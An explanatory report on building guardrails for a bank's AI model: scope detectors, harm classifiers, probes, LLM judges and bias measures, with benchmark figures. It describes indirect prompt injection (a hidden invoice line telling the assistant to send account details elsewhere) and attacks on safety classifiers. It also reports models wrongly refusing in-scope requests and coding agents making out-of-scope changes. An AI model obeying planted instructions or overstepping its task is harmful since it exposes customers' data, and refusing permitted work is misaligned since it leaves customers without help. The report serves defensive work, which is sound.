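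Synthetic data can't show how well the detectors work on real requests. GPT-4o generated both the scopes and the requests, and many of its off-topic examples, such as a request for a Python program, were far from the application's subject. The detectors also scored at least 0.96 on pairs generated by other language models, but those models may produce off-topic questions similar to GPT-4o's. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that real use might differ significantly from the synthetic data. The agency has used the detector internally since September 2024, but the paper gives no accuracy figures for live traffic.

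The way test questions are written can affect the error rate more than the choice of system being tested. In *Beyond Single-Policy*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used four methods to generate tests for the same 30 invented companies. The same two models' error rate ranged from 4% with the simplest method to 32% with the method designed to find conflicts between rules.

About half the prompts in the Singapore test were off-topic, and about 99% of the cross-encoder's flags were correct. If only 2% of prompts to the bank's assistant are off-topic, about 67% of the flags would be correct, and the cross-encoder's scores would need adjusting. In the test, a well-calibrated score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that the prompt is off-topic. At a 2% base rate, the bank has to multiply those odds by 2/98, which gives a probability of about 16%.

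### Gates that learn only from in-scope traffic

A bank can collect plenty of ordinary banking questions, but it can't list everything else people might ask. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, therefore built a gate that learns only from in-scope text. It uses the internal activity of a language model, which processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, a separate network called a sparse autoencoder translates the activity into about 16,000 features, many of which correspond to recognisable subjects. The gate discards features that are common in all kinds of text and keeps the ten strongest of the rest.

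During training, the gate counts how often each feature i in one layer occurs with each feature j in the next, and uses these counts to estimate the probability p(j | i). For a new request, it averages −ln p(j | i) over all pairs of active features and all layers. A high average means the request is unlike the training text. Suppose, in the bank's ordinary traffic, a "savings" feature leads to an "interest rates" feature with probability 0.3 and to a "tax law" feature with probability 0.001. The values for these two transitions are 1.2 and 6.9, so a tax question should have a higher average.

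The gate worked well for some topics but poorly for others. In a test on news articles, one category was in scope and the other three were out of scope. With the threshold set to catch 95% of out-of-scope articles, the smaller of two models rejected between 3% and 51% of in-scope articles, depending on which category was in scope. On CLINC150, the smaller model rejected 83% of in-scope queries and the larger model rejected 48%. Shaheen and Mendelson attribute this to features that are too coarse to separate 150 specific intents. The distinction between asking how much interest an account earned and asking how to treat that interest on a tax return may be equally fine-grained.

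Some apparent mistakes were labeling problems. For example, the gate trained on business news accepted a story about the computer maker Gateway's quarterly loss, which the dataset labels as science and technology.

Even if the bank rents its assistant's model, it could run a small open model just for this gate. As with any baseline, the bank would first have to remove tax questions from the training traffic.

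### How well assistants keep to their scope

The detector has less to catch if the assistant itself declines out-of-scope requests. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether assistants do this, using 21 assistants, each defined by a system prompt that set out its role, what it should answer and what it must refuse. The assistants ran on 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each assistant received 50 in-scope questions per language and 3,351 plain off-topic questions from academic tests, along with versions of those off-topic questions disguised to look in-scope.

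Three large models (Llama-3.3 70B, Qwen-3 235B and Gemma-3 27B) missed 12.24% of plain off-topic questions and about 83% of disguised ones. The paper's introduction gives the second figure as 70.72%, but the results table shows that this is the increase in percentage points. In English, the 12 models in the main comparison missed an average of about 30% of plain questions and 74% of disguised ones.

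The benchmark's overall score is the harmonic mean of two rates: the share of in-scope questions that the assistant accepts (A) and the share of off-topic questions that it refuses (R). R is the average for plain and disguised questions. In English, Qwen-3 235B accepted 99.05% of in-scope questions and refused 99.32% of plain off-topic questions and 28.70% of disguised ones:

R = (99.32 + 28.70) / 2 = 64.01

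Score = 2AR / (A + R) = 2 × 99.05 × 64.01 / (99.05 + 64.01) = 77.77

The model scored 78 even though it let through 71% of the disguised questions. The bank should look at the three rates separately, because its customers may rarely disguise their questions.

Some closed models from 2025 did much better. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored 97, while GPT-5 scored 89 because it missed 37% of disguised questions. Model size was a poor predictor of the score. With reasoning switched on, Qwen-3 30B scored 89 and the slightly larger Qwen-3 32B scored only 34, so the bank has to test the exact model and settings it plans to use.

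One failure also made later ones more likely. In a test with a human resources assistant, Llama-3.3 70B normally refused 99.6% of plain off-topic questions, but only 53% after it had answered one disguised question. The bank should therefore check the rest of a conversation more closely after one confirmed violation.

Liu and colleagues tested nine models, most of them released in early 2026, on requests closer to Brandt's, where the assistant should answer one part and decline another. For example, a customer with diabetes asks about lunch products, and the company allows product information but forbids personal medical advice. They wrote 900 requests that each involved at least two company rules. The average error rate was 33%, ranging from 16% for GPT-5.5 to 49% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Five of the models also answered questions that involved only one rule at a time, and their error rates on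 those were 2% to 4%.

An LLM judge scored the answers. In a human check of 200 of them, the judge had caught 69.6% of errors and wrongly flagged 4.7% of correct answers. If those rates hold for all the answers, the correction for detector errors used earlier gives a true error rate of (33.1 − 4.7) / (69.6 − 4.7), or about 44%.

Such mixed requests are common. Of 1,000 human-labelled cases from deployed chatbots, 47.6% involved more than one rule, and those cases were about three times as likely as the others to produce an error. Liu and colleagues also sent 30 test requests to each of the chatbots of three American city governments, which answered 44 of the 90 incorrectly. The researchers chose these requests to provoke errors, so residents probably see a lower error rate.

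### LLM judges with a company's rules

Even LLM judges have difficulty applying a long list of rules. *Policy Compliance of User Requests in Natural Language for AI Systems* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2026) introduced a benchmark of requests to check against an organisation's policies, and several models struggled with the task. *CompliBench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges could find breaches in whole conversations. It contains 318 synthetic customer-service dialogues involving an airline, a healthcare company and an insurer, averaging 16.6 turns and 3.7 breaches each. The researchers created each breach by changing one of the assistant's guidelines, so they knew which turns were wrong. The judge received the original guidelines and had to decide, for each of the assistant's turns, which guideline applied and whether the turn broke it.

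| Judge | Breaches found | Compliant turns fully correct | Conversations with every turn correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91–95% | 88–92% | 49–57% |
| GPT-5 | 78–84% | 92–93% | 28–47% |
| GPT-4o | 51–57% | 83–90% | 11–18% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained for the task | 87–89% | 87–89% | 39–51% |

The ranges cover the three companies. Small errors add up over a conversation, which helps explain the alarming figures in the last column. If its errors were independent, a judge that was right on 96% of turns would get every turn of a 17-turn conversation right only half the time. The researchers also preferred breaches that another LLM judge had missed, so the bank's judge might find a larger share of ordinary breaches.

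The table doesn't give a false positive rate. A compliant turn counts as fully correct only if the judge also names the right guideline, but a judge that names the wrong guideline may still correctly find no violation. GPT-5's false positive rate could therefore be as high as about 8%, or much lower. Even a 2% rate would mean 1,000 false alarms a day if the judge read all 50,000 of the bank's daily exchanges.

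Yang and colleagues manually sorted 464 of GPT-5's errors into eight types. The examples in the table apply each type to the bank.

| Error type | On compliant turns | On breaches | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong guideline applied | 119 | 180 | Judging tax advice under the rule for explaining interest statements |
| Overly strict reading | 25 | 0 | Requiring the exact words "consult a tax adviser" |
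| Faulty chain of reasoning | 25 | 1 | Assuming that the assistant must verify identity before it can mention an adviser |
| Key evidence ignored | 19 | 33 | Overlooking that a required referral is missing |
| Meaning misunderstood | 12 | 1 | Reading "I can't say whether it's deductible" as tax advice |
| Compliant behaviour flagged | 5 | 0 | Flagging a link to the interest statement |
| Met requirement judged unmet | 3 | 0 | Objecting that the assistant didn't ask for an account number the customer had already given |
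| Non-equivalent behaviour accepted | 0 | 41 | Accepting "most landlords deduct this" in place of a referral |

GPT-5 was too strict with compliant turns and too lenient with breaches. Changing the threshold would therefore reduce one kind of error but probably increase the other. Most errors came from applying the wrong guideline, so giving the judge fewer guidelines to choose from should help.

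Liu and colleagues found that their judge, Gemini 3 Flash, caught only 26% of the errors that people had found when it received a company's full list of rules, but 70% when it received a short statement of what that particular answer should provide and avoid. Precision was almost the same. A bank can't write such a statement for every incoming message, but it could write one for each common kind of borderline request and use embeddings to pick the right one. Some errors would then come from picking the wrong statement.

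A bank with labelled examples could also train its own judge. Before training, Qwen3-8B found only 26% to 32% of breaches. The researchers trained it on 1,400 examples from the airline alone, and it then did nearly as well on the other two companies as on the airline. The model is small enough for a bank to run on its own computers, so customers' messages would not have to go to another supplier.

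### Borderline requests and wrong refusals

The bank could write its statements for tax-related requests like this:

| Request | Reply should provide | Reply should avoid |
|---|---|---|
| "Where can I download my tax certificate?" | Directions to the document | Nothing specific |
| "Is savings interest taxable?" | A link to the tax authority's guidance | A conclusion about the customer's own tax |
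| "Can I offset it against my rental loss?" | The interest statement and a suggestion to ask an adviser | Any view on whether the loss is deductible |

Two people at the bank may disagree about the second row, so the bank should have both label the same sample before concluding that a detector gets such cases wrong. In the third row, a simple guardrail is a bad fit for Brandt because blocking her message would leave her without both the statement and the suggestion. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* recommends refusing or redirecting out-of-scope queries, and redirecting is usually better for a customer with a real problem.

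Wrong refusals can easily outnumber correct ones. With the error rates assumed earlier, a guardrail would turn away about ten legitimate messages for every tax question it stopped. Even without a guardrail, models refuse some legitimate requests. In OffTopicEval, GPT-4o mini refused 35% of in-scope questions and Mistral 24B refused 27%, although Mistral had the highest English score in the main comparison of open-weight models. In *ScopeBench* (2026), a test about cultural norms, Claude Haiku 4.5 avoided answering about 20% of the items, typically by introducing itself as an AI assistant and recommending academic sources. None of the other 20 models avoided more than 0.9%. Asking again produced the same refusal, so a customer refused this way couldn't get an answer by retrying.

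Attempts to enforce scope can make models reject more in-scope questions. Lei and colleagues added a reminder to each message telling the model to focus on its system prompt. Llama-3.3 70B's score rose from 54 to 95, and it still accepted 98% of in-scope questions. Gemma-3 27B's acceptance of in-scope questions fell from 74% to 37%. Mistral 24B's rose from 73% to 80% in English but fell from 67% to 19% in Hindi. A bank that tested Mistral with the reminder only in English would not have seen that it rejected most in-scope questions from Hindi-speaking customers.

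The bank can choose a blocking threshold by comparing the cost of a wrong refusal, W, with the cost of a missed violation, M. It should block a prompt when the probability of a violation is above W / (W + M). If a wrong refusal costs $5, because the customer telephones instead, and a missed violation costs $45 on average, the threshold is 10%. If 2% of prompts are off-topic, that probability corresponds to a cross-encoder score of about 0.85. Teams at the Singapore agency typically use thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6, which may suit their traffic but would block too many prompts at this bank.

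No threshold will help if the system prompt is vague. Chua and colleagues point out that "off-topic" means little for an assistant told to chat about anything. "Help our customers with their finances" is almost as bad, since it arguably covers tax advice. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) measured the effect of a clear scope on coding agents. With the original requests, Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code made out-of-scope changes in 13, 54 and 24 of 128 tasks. After the researchers added an explicit statement of what each task allowed, none of the agents made out-of-scope changes, although the permission checks wrongly blocked up to 6% of legitimate actions. A bank probably can't achieve the same result, because its system prompt has to cover thousands of different conversations instead of one task, but writing down the common borderline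 cases takes little effort.

### What a rising off-topic rate can mean

Out-of-scope requests also show what customers want and can't get. Chithari and colleagues store each rated question with its rating and the start of its answer, and plan to use this feedback to find gaps in the archive's documentation. A bank can similarly group flagged prompts by topic and count how many different customers ask about each.

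Suppose the number of off-topic prompts rises from 1,000 to 1,300 a day. If the extra 300 come from 280 customers asking about tax on savings, the bank has found unmet demand and could publish an article or offer appointments with an adviser. If they come from three accounts asking for computer code, people are using the assistant as a free general chatbot, as reportedly happened to the restaurant chain Chipotle. If they concern a savings product that the bank launched last week and forgot to add to the system prompt, the questions are legitimate and the bank needs to correct S. As with any rise in flags, the bank should read a sample before it acts.

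A falling rate is harder to interpret because customers who have been refused three times may stop asking the assistant about tax and phone the bank instead. The bank should therefore compare the rate with the topics of the calls it receives.

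## Detecting safety problems

The bank has to write its own definition of tax advice, but it can use a supplier's definition for most kinds of harm. A bank and a tax-preparation company would both find a request for help building a weapon unacceptable, so a supplier can train one detector for many deployers. The bank still has to decide which harms to add. For example, a general detector may not recognise that advice on splitting cash deposits to avoid reporting is a serious matter for a bank.

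### From a written policy to a detector

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI built the classifier behind its moderation service. The researchers started with five categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. They also distinguished levels of severity. A neutral mention of an ethnic group is acceptable, a derogatory stereotype is hateful, and a call for violence against the group belongs in the worst subcategory. People then labelled texts according to written instructions, which the researchers clarified whenever labellers and auditors disagreed.

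Harmful examples were hard to find. Only 0.04% of sampled prompts involved self-harm, so labellers would have to read about 250,000 random prompts to find 100 examples. OpenAI instead gave them a mixture of random prompts, prompts that the current model scored as probably harmful, and prompts with scores near 0.5, where the model was least certain. This produced up to 22 times as many harmful examples, which at best would cut the 250,000 prompts to about 11,000. For the rarest categories, OpenAI used GPT-3 to generate additional examples.

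The rarity of harmful texts also makes it harder to check the labels. A labeller who marked everything as harmless would be right about self-harm 99.96% of the time. For each category, OpenAI's auditors therefore checked ten texts that labellers had marked as harmful and ten that the model scored above 50%.

An early version of the classifier confidently labelled the phrase "black women." as hateful. The researchers added 69,000 artificial sentences to the training data, applying the same insults to groups of people (hateful) and to objects such as blankets (harmless), so that the classifier could not rely on the insult or the group alone. For hateful content, average precision across all levels of recall rose from 0.417 to 0.551.

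Meta's Llama Guard (2023) was an early downloadable detector of this kind. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), Meta made it by training the language model Llama 2 to classify prompts and replies. *TRACE* (2026) reports that Llama Guard was trained on 13,997 examples and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard (2025) on 1.19 million.

### Why older detectors failed on chatbot prompts

Many early detectors were trained on social media posts, where people usually state their views directly. Chatbot users instead ask questions and give instructions. The request "Please write a joke that will humiliate my coworker" is polite and contains no insult, so a detector that looks for insults misses it.

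In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied 10,166 real prompts from the public demo of the chatbot Vicuna. About 7% were toxic. They tested four existing detectors, then trained a small language model, RoBERTa, on different datasets.

| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 84% | 12% |
| Google's Perspective | 91% | 3% |
| HateBERT | 6% | 77% |
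| ToxDectRoberta | 76% | 22% |
| RoBERTa trained on six older datasets | 50% | 37% |
| RoBERTa trained on half of ToxicChat | 76% | 69% |

Training on about 5,000 chatbot prompts worked better than training on much larger collections of other text. Newer detectors also score much higher. OpenAI's moderation service had an F1 of 0.21 on ToxicChat, while *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports about 0.80 for both of OpenAI's newer models. A detector with equal precision and recall at that level still misses about one toxic prompt in five. ToxicChat has been public since 2023, so newer models may have seen some of it in training.

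More than 99% of ToxicChat is in English, and progress in other languages is harder to judge. *PolyGuard* (2025) introduced a detector trained on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages. It did 5.5% better than earlier detectors across several tests. Qwen3Guard covers 119 languages, but *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) points out that both detectors rely heavily on machine translations of English data. A detector trained that way may not recognise how a Turkish speaker would naturally express despair.

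The tests have similar weaknesses. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) describes one large benchmark limited to five major European languages and another, covering 12 languages, in which native speakers wrote only a fraction of the prompts. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) concludes that methods that work in English routinely do worse in languages with little training text, and can suppress harmless dialect. A supplier's list of supported languages therefore isn't evidence of good recall in those languages. The bank needs its own Turkish-speaking staff to write test prompts in Turkish rather than translate them.

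### Classifiers trained on a written constitution

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, showed that a language model could produce most of a safety classifier's training examples from a written policy, called a constitution. The constitution lists both forbidden and permitted content. On chemical weapons, for example, it forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals and permits explanations of household ones. The permitted list limits wrong refusals by teaching the classifier which content to allow.

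A language model writes prompts and replies for each category, and software then rephrases and translates them for variety. The researchers train one classifier to read prompts and another to read replies. The reply classifier updates its score after every token, so it can stop a reply partway through.

The researchers tried many combinations of thresholds and chose the one with the highest recall that kept false positives within fixed limits. For example, on real multi-turn conversations from WildChat, the classifiers could wrongly refuse at most 0.5% more than the unprotected model did. The final test included 5,681 attempts to obtain chemical-weapons information with techniques left out of training. The protected model blocked 95% of them, compared with 14% for the model alone. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points and increased computation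 by 23.7%.

Anthropic also invited 405 people to attack an earlier prototype, and none got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. But that prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so this result doesn't show how well the later, more usable version would have resisted these attacks. Attackers who adapt to a detector lower its recall below what any fixed test measures.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, made the system much cheaper. A single classifier now reads each reply together with its prompt, since a reply can look harmless until one knows the question. A probe, a very small classifier that reads the main model's internal activity, first checks everything and passes on about 5.5% of traffic. For those exchanges, the system combines the probe's score with the classifier's:

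z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the combined score is −0.25. With a threshold of zero, the classifier's score would outweigh the probe's and the reply would go through. The table compares this system with three earlier versions.

| System | Computing cost | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
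| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for prompt and reply together | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is the clearest result. The paper compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but its own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, and two of the intermediate systems had lower refusal rates than the final one. The evidence on robustness is also weaker than the table suggests. Attackers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. At the oldest system's rate, they would have found about 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

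At a refusal rate of 0.05%, a bank that receives 50,000 prompts a day would block about 25 of them, including any blocked by mistake. But the system detects only requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so it would not flag a customer who was thinking about suicide.

### Detectors that read the bank's own policy

A trained classifier learns only from labelled examples, so a change in the written policy usually means retraining. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two downloadable models that take the policy as input along with the text to be checked. Each model reasons about how the policy applies and returns a decision with its reasoning. The bank could add a rule about cash deposits and use it the same day. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a less flexible system, in which each request can specify the categories to check and how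 sensitive the detector should be.

OpenAI's internal test counted a text as correct only if the model classified it correctly under all of several policies, so the scores are lower than they would be if each policy were scored separately. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model got 46.3% of texts right, GPT-5 got 43.2%, and Safety Reasoner, the internal tool on which OpenAI based the gpt-oss-safeguard models, got 52.2%. OpenAI gives neither the number of policies nor a false positive rate, so a bank can't work out how many harmless prompts the models would flag.

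*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) is an outside test with 1,000 invented conversations on subjects such as fraud, privacy and specialised advice. The detector had to name exactly the rules that each conversation broke. Some policies contained only independent rules, while others added exceptions and conditions, as a bank's policy probably would. For example, a bank might forbid its assistant to explain how fraud checks work but let it tell a customer why a check stopped her own payment.

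| Detector | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% |

The smaller model can apply a rule with exceptions fairly well, but it can't work through a long policy full of such rules. Checking one rule at a time helps, though someone first has to link each rule to the exceptions that affect it. The policies with exceptions averaged 29 rules, so checking each rule separately would require the bank to run over 1.4 million checks a day on 50,000 exchanges.

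Some of the errors may be in the test's labels, because language models wrote and labelled the test. Human experts agreed with more than 90% of the labels they reviewed. GPT-5.5 also refused to process 7.9% of the cases when given the whole policy, and the scores exclude those cases. A bank that used it as a judge would need a plan for conversations that the model refuses to process, since these may be among the worst.

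OpenAI reports that its reasoning models can be less accurate than a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples, and that reasoning about every text is slow and compute-intensive. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used up to 16% of OpenAI's total computing power. For self-harm and biology, the company therefore runs a small classifier with high recall first and sends only the relevant texts to Safety Reasoner.

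### Probes inside the main model

As a language model processes a prompt, it turns each token into a list of numbers called activations. A probe takes these activations as input, so it doesn't have to process the text again. The simplest probe multiplies each token's activations by learned weights and averages the results over the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while even a small separate language model needs about 8 billion.

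A probe that averages its scores over all tokens can miss a short harmful request in a long prompt. Suppose the 20 tokens of a harmful request score 5 each and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 0.2, and a threshold of zero catches the request. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the average is −0.99, and the probe misses it. If the probe instead averages each run of ten tokens and keeps the highest average, the score is 5 in both cases.

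In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches at Google DeepMind. They used probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and compared the probes with Flash itself acting as an LLM judge. The window probe in the table also learns which tokens in each run to weight most heavily.

| Test | Averaging probe | Window probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
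|---|---|---|---|
| False positives, ordinary coding prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False positives, harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| False positives, very long harmless prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Recall, short attack requests | 86% | 91% | 91% |
| Recall, attack requests in very long prompts | 1% | 97% | 94% |
| Recall, conversations that turn harmful | 37% | 74% | 86% |

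The averaging probe would have looked acceptable in tests on short prompts alone. Keeping the highest score carries the opposite risk of false alarms, because a longer prompt gives the probe more chances to make a mistake. One probe that kept only the highest-scoring tokens flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

The window probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language-model judges. When the probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain 8% to Flash, the overall error was lower than with either alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. Google has since added probes for detecting misuse to its public Gemini products.

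A bank that rents its assistant's model usually can't read the activations, so it depends on the supplier to offer a probe. It could run a small open model to get activations, but it would have to pay to run this second model on every prompt and would lose most of the savings.

### Independent comparisons

Each company tested its own detector on its own data, and the tests cover different kinds of harm, so their figures can't be used to determine which design is best. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) ran several detectors on the same items, about half of them harmful, from seven public test sets. Six general-purpose open models wrongly flagged an average of 33% of harmless items, and each of the four dedicated detectors wrongly flagged fewer. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and Google's ShieldGemma missed 50.2%.

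ShieldGemma did badly partly because its policy covers only four types of harm. It can do very well on questions that fit its policy. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports that small versions of ShieldGemma and Llama Guard each blocked over 98% of harmful medical queries. ShieldGemma wrongly blocked 1.3% of harmless ones, compared with 6.4% for Llama Guard. OpenAI's moderation service blocked only 46% of the harmful queries, with almost no false alarms. A bank should therefore compare a detector's list of harms with its own before it compares scores.

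A detector's size also matters. In *Omni-UBench* (2026), which tests images and sound as well as text, two of the three best detectors were general-purpose models. The top one had 311 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), while the best dedicated detector had 7 billion.

Hu also shows why no detector is best for everyone. If π is the share of harmful prompts, F the false positive rate, M the share of harmful prompts missed, and λ the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm, the average cost per prompt is:

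R = (1 − π)F + πλM

Gemma-2-9B flagged 27.2% of harmless prompts and missed 7.5% of harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 9.8% and missed 54.1%. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, OLMo is the better choice unless a miss is at least 370 times as bad as a false alarm. A missed insult probably isn't that bad, but a missed suicide threat could easily be worse, so the bank should set a separate threshold for each type of harm.

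Setting thresholds requires scores that match the actual probability of harm, but all six general-purpose models were overconfident. One correction is to divide each model's raw score by a constant, which the bank can estimate from labelled examples. For Llama-3.1-8B the best constant was 9. A raw score of 4.5 converts to a 99% probability of harm, but dividing it by 9 gives 0.5, which converts to 62%. The correction doesn't change how the model ranks prompts, so it can't fix a detector that ranks them badly.

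### Harmless prompts with alarming words

Some safe prompts sound dangerous, such as "How do I kill a standing order?" when a customer asks a bank's assistant. XSTest, a widely used test, measures whether a system can tell such prompts from dangerous ones. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes it as containing 250 safe prompts of ten types and 200 unsafe prompts. The unsafe prompts are necessary because a detector that flagged nothing would get all the safe prompts right.

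In Hu's comparison, even the more balanced models raised more false alarms on XSTest than on a set of Reddit conversations. Two models flagged a sentence in which someone described coming out to their parents as hard but freeing. OLMo did not flag a statement that contained no slur but said disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. Both mistakes suggest that the models rely too much on individual words.

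More capable models also make such mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash, when used as a judge, wrongly flagged harmless security questions about 47 times as often as ordinary coding prompts. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a forbidden claim as the assistant's own view when the assistant had only quoted or denied it.

At a bank, these errors affect customers who urgently need help. Someone who writes "A man threatened me and made me transfer $4,000" uses words associated with crime because she is a victim. General tests contain few such messages, so the bank should collect a few hundred from its own fraud department and see how many its detector flags. This hand-picked sample won't predict how many false alarms will occur each day, but the bank can use it to compare detectors. The bank can also send flagged messages of this kind to a person instead of refusing them.

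### When no single message is dangerous

Over twenty minutes, a customer asks the assistant how soon a missed payment goes to a debt collector, whether his wife would inherit his debts, whether his life insurance is still valid, and how to give her access to his account tonight. Each is an ordinary banking question, but together they may mean that he is thinking about suicide.

A detector that scores messages one at a time discards this evidence. Suppose one customer in 10,000 is in danger, and each of the four questions is four times as common among those customers as among others. One question raises the probability only to 0.04%. If the questions are independent pieces of evidence, all four together multiply the odds by 4⁴, or 256, and raise the probability to about 2.5%. That is still low, so the assistant shouldn't lock his account or call the police. But it could ask how he is doing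 and offer a crisis line or a conversation with a staff member, which would do little harm if he is only putting his affairs in order.

Most of the tests described so far can't show whether a detector would notice him. ToxicChat contains only the first message of each conversation, and Hu's comparison covers only single turns. Kramár and colleagues tested whole conversations, but about cyberattacks rather than distress. They generated some in which harmful intent emerged over several turns, and others that looked similar but stayed harmless. The window probe caught 74% of the harmful conversations, compared with 91% of harmful short requests. Flash caught 86% of the harmful conversations but wrongly flagged 20% of the harmless ones, compared with 11% for the probe. The percentages imply only about 61 harmless conversations, so the difference in false alarms could be chance.

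The bank could give a policy-reading detector the whole conversation after every message, but the detector would reread the early messages each time. It would use less compute to reread everything only when a message mentions a relevant subject, such as debt, death or insurance. The detector's rule should describe the combination, because a rule against "mentions of suicide" would miss this customer.

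### Instructions hidden in documents

The hijacking text may come from someone other than the user. If Anna Brandt uploads an invoice and asks the assistant to explain it, an attacker may have added a line to the invoice, perhaps in tiny print, instructing the assistant to send her account details elsewhere. A language model receives her question and the invoice as one stream of text, so it may follow the attacker's instruction. A check on Brandt's own message can't detect this attack, which is called indirect prompt injection.

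The bank therefore has to check each document or tool result before the model reads it. A detector can look for text that is addressed to an AI system or meant to change its task. A second check can compare the assistant's next step with the customer's request. For example, if a customer asks for an explanation of an invoice, the assistant doesn't need to send an email. This check works even when the detector has missed the hidden text, provided it runs before the assistant acts.

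Ordinary harm detectors are poorly suited to catching injected instructions, which may contain nothing offensive. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3 on AgentDojo, a test in which assistants carry out tasks using data that contains planted instructions. Llama Guard 3 flagged 54% of the injections and wrongly blocked 10% of legitimate tasks. There were only 35 injections, so the true recall could be from about 38% to 70%. On a separate set of policy violations, Llama Guard 3 caught 85% and wrongly blocked 9%. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, five general-purpose models ranked an injection above a legitimate task between 55% and 92% of the time, but that result is based on only nine injections.

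The problem is worse when injections are rare. If one document in 10,000 contains an injection and these error rates apply to documents, only about one flag in 1,850 would be correct. Words typical of injections also cause false alarms in harmless text. A bank's own fraud advice may say "Ignore any previous email that asked for your PIN", which resembles an injection but is meant for people. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) used NotInject, a set of harmless texts containing such words, and found that Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and IBM's Granite became more likely to raise false alarms as the number of these words increased. Its own detector, LLaDA-Guard, raised no false alarms on the set.

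An LLM judge that looks for injections has to read them and may follow their instructions. OpenAI tested whether a user's message could make gpt-oss-safeguard produce a phrase that its system instructions prohibited. The larger model avoided the phrase 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%. Both did worse than the models OpenAI made them from. The test used the models as chatbots, so the rates may differ when they classify documents, but a bank still shouldn't rely on such a judge alone. An injection that gets past every detector can do much less damage if the assistant can read only the current customer's records and can't send anything outside the bank.

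## Detecting bias

A detector that reads one prompt, reply or conversation can find only one of the three problems that people call bias.

| Problem | Example at the bank | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Prejudiced content | A customer writes, "Don't put me through to a foreigner" | The message itself |
| Unequal answers | The assistant explains a fee refund to Anna Brandt but tells Ayşe Yılmaz to visit a branch | A comparison of answers to the same question |
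| Uneven detectors and refusals | A guardrail blocks more harmless messages when customers write in imperfect English | A comparison of error rates between groups |

In the last two cases, each exchange may look reasonable on its own, because some customers do need to visit a branch and every guardrail blocks some harmless messages.

### Prejudice in a single message

Harm classifiers can catch openly hateful messages, but many messages that mention prejudice are harmless. A customer who asks, "My landlord says foreigners can't get a mortgage. Is he right?" is repeating a prejudiced claim and deserves a helpful answer. *Bias Ahead* (2026) argues for flagging prompts on sensitive subjects, such as immigration or disability, before the model answers, because they are more likely to lead to a biased reply. The bank should use these flags only to check the reply more closely, since the customer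 has done nothing wrong.

Replies can also rely on stereotypes without containing an offensive sentence. *Evaluating Implicit Biases in LLM Reasoning through Logic Grid Puzzles* (2025) ran the safety detector Llama Guard 4 on 504 puzzles and a model's solutions to them. The puzzles test whether a model reasons better when the right answer fits a stereotype. Llama Guard 4 flagged only one or two, as defamation. This isn't surprising, because the bias lies in the model's accuracy across many puzzles, and each solution may look harmless.

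### How a lender measures bias

Classical tools compare groups directly. Hardt, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Amazon SageMaker Clarify*, describe a tool that needs two things for each record: a group label and a yes-or-no decision. Its simplest measure for a model's decisions is the difference in positive proportions:

DPPL = (share of group A approved) − (share of group B approved)

Suppose a lender's model makes these decisions:

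| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Small loans | 280 of 400 approved (70%) | 70 of 100 approved (70%) |
| Large loans | 20 of 100 approved (20%) | 20 of 100 approved (20%) |
| All loans | 300 of 500 approved (60%) | 90 of 200 approved (45%) |

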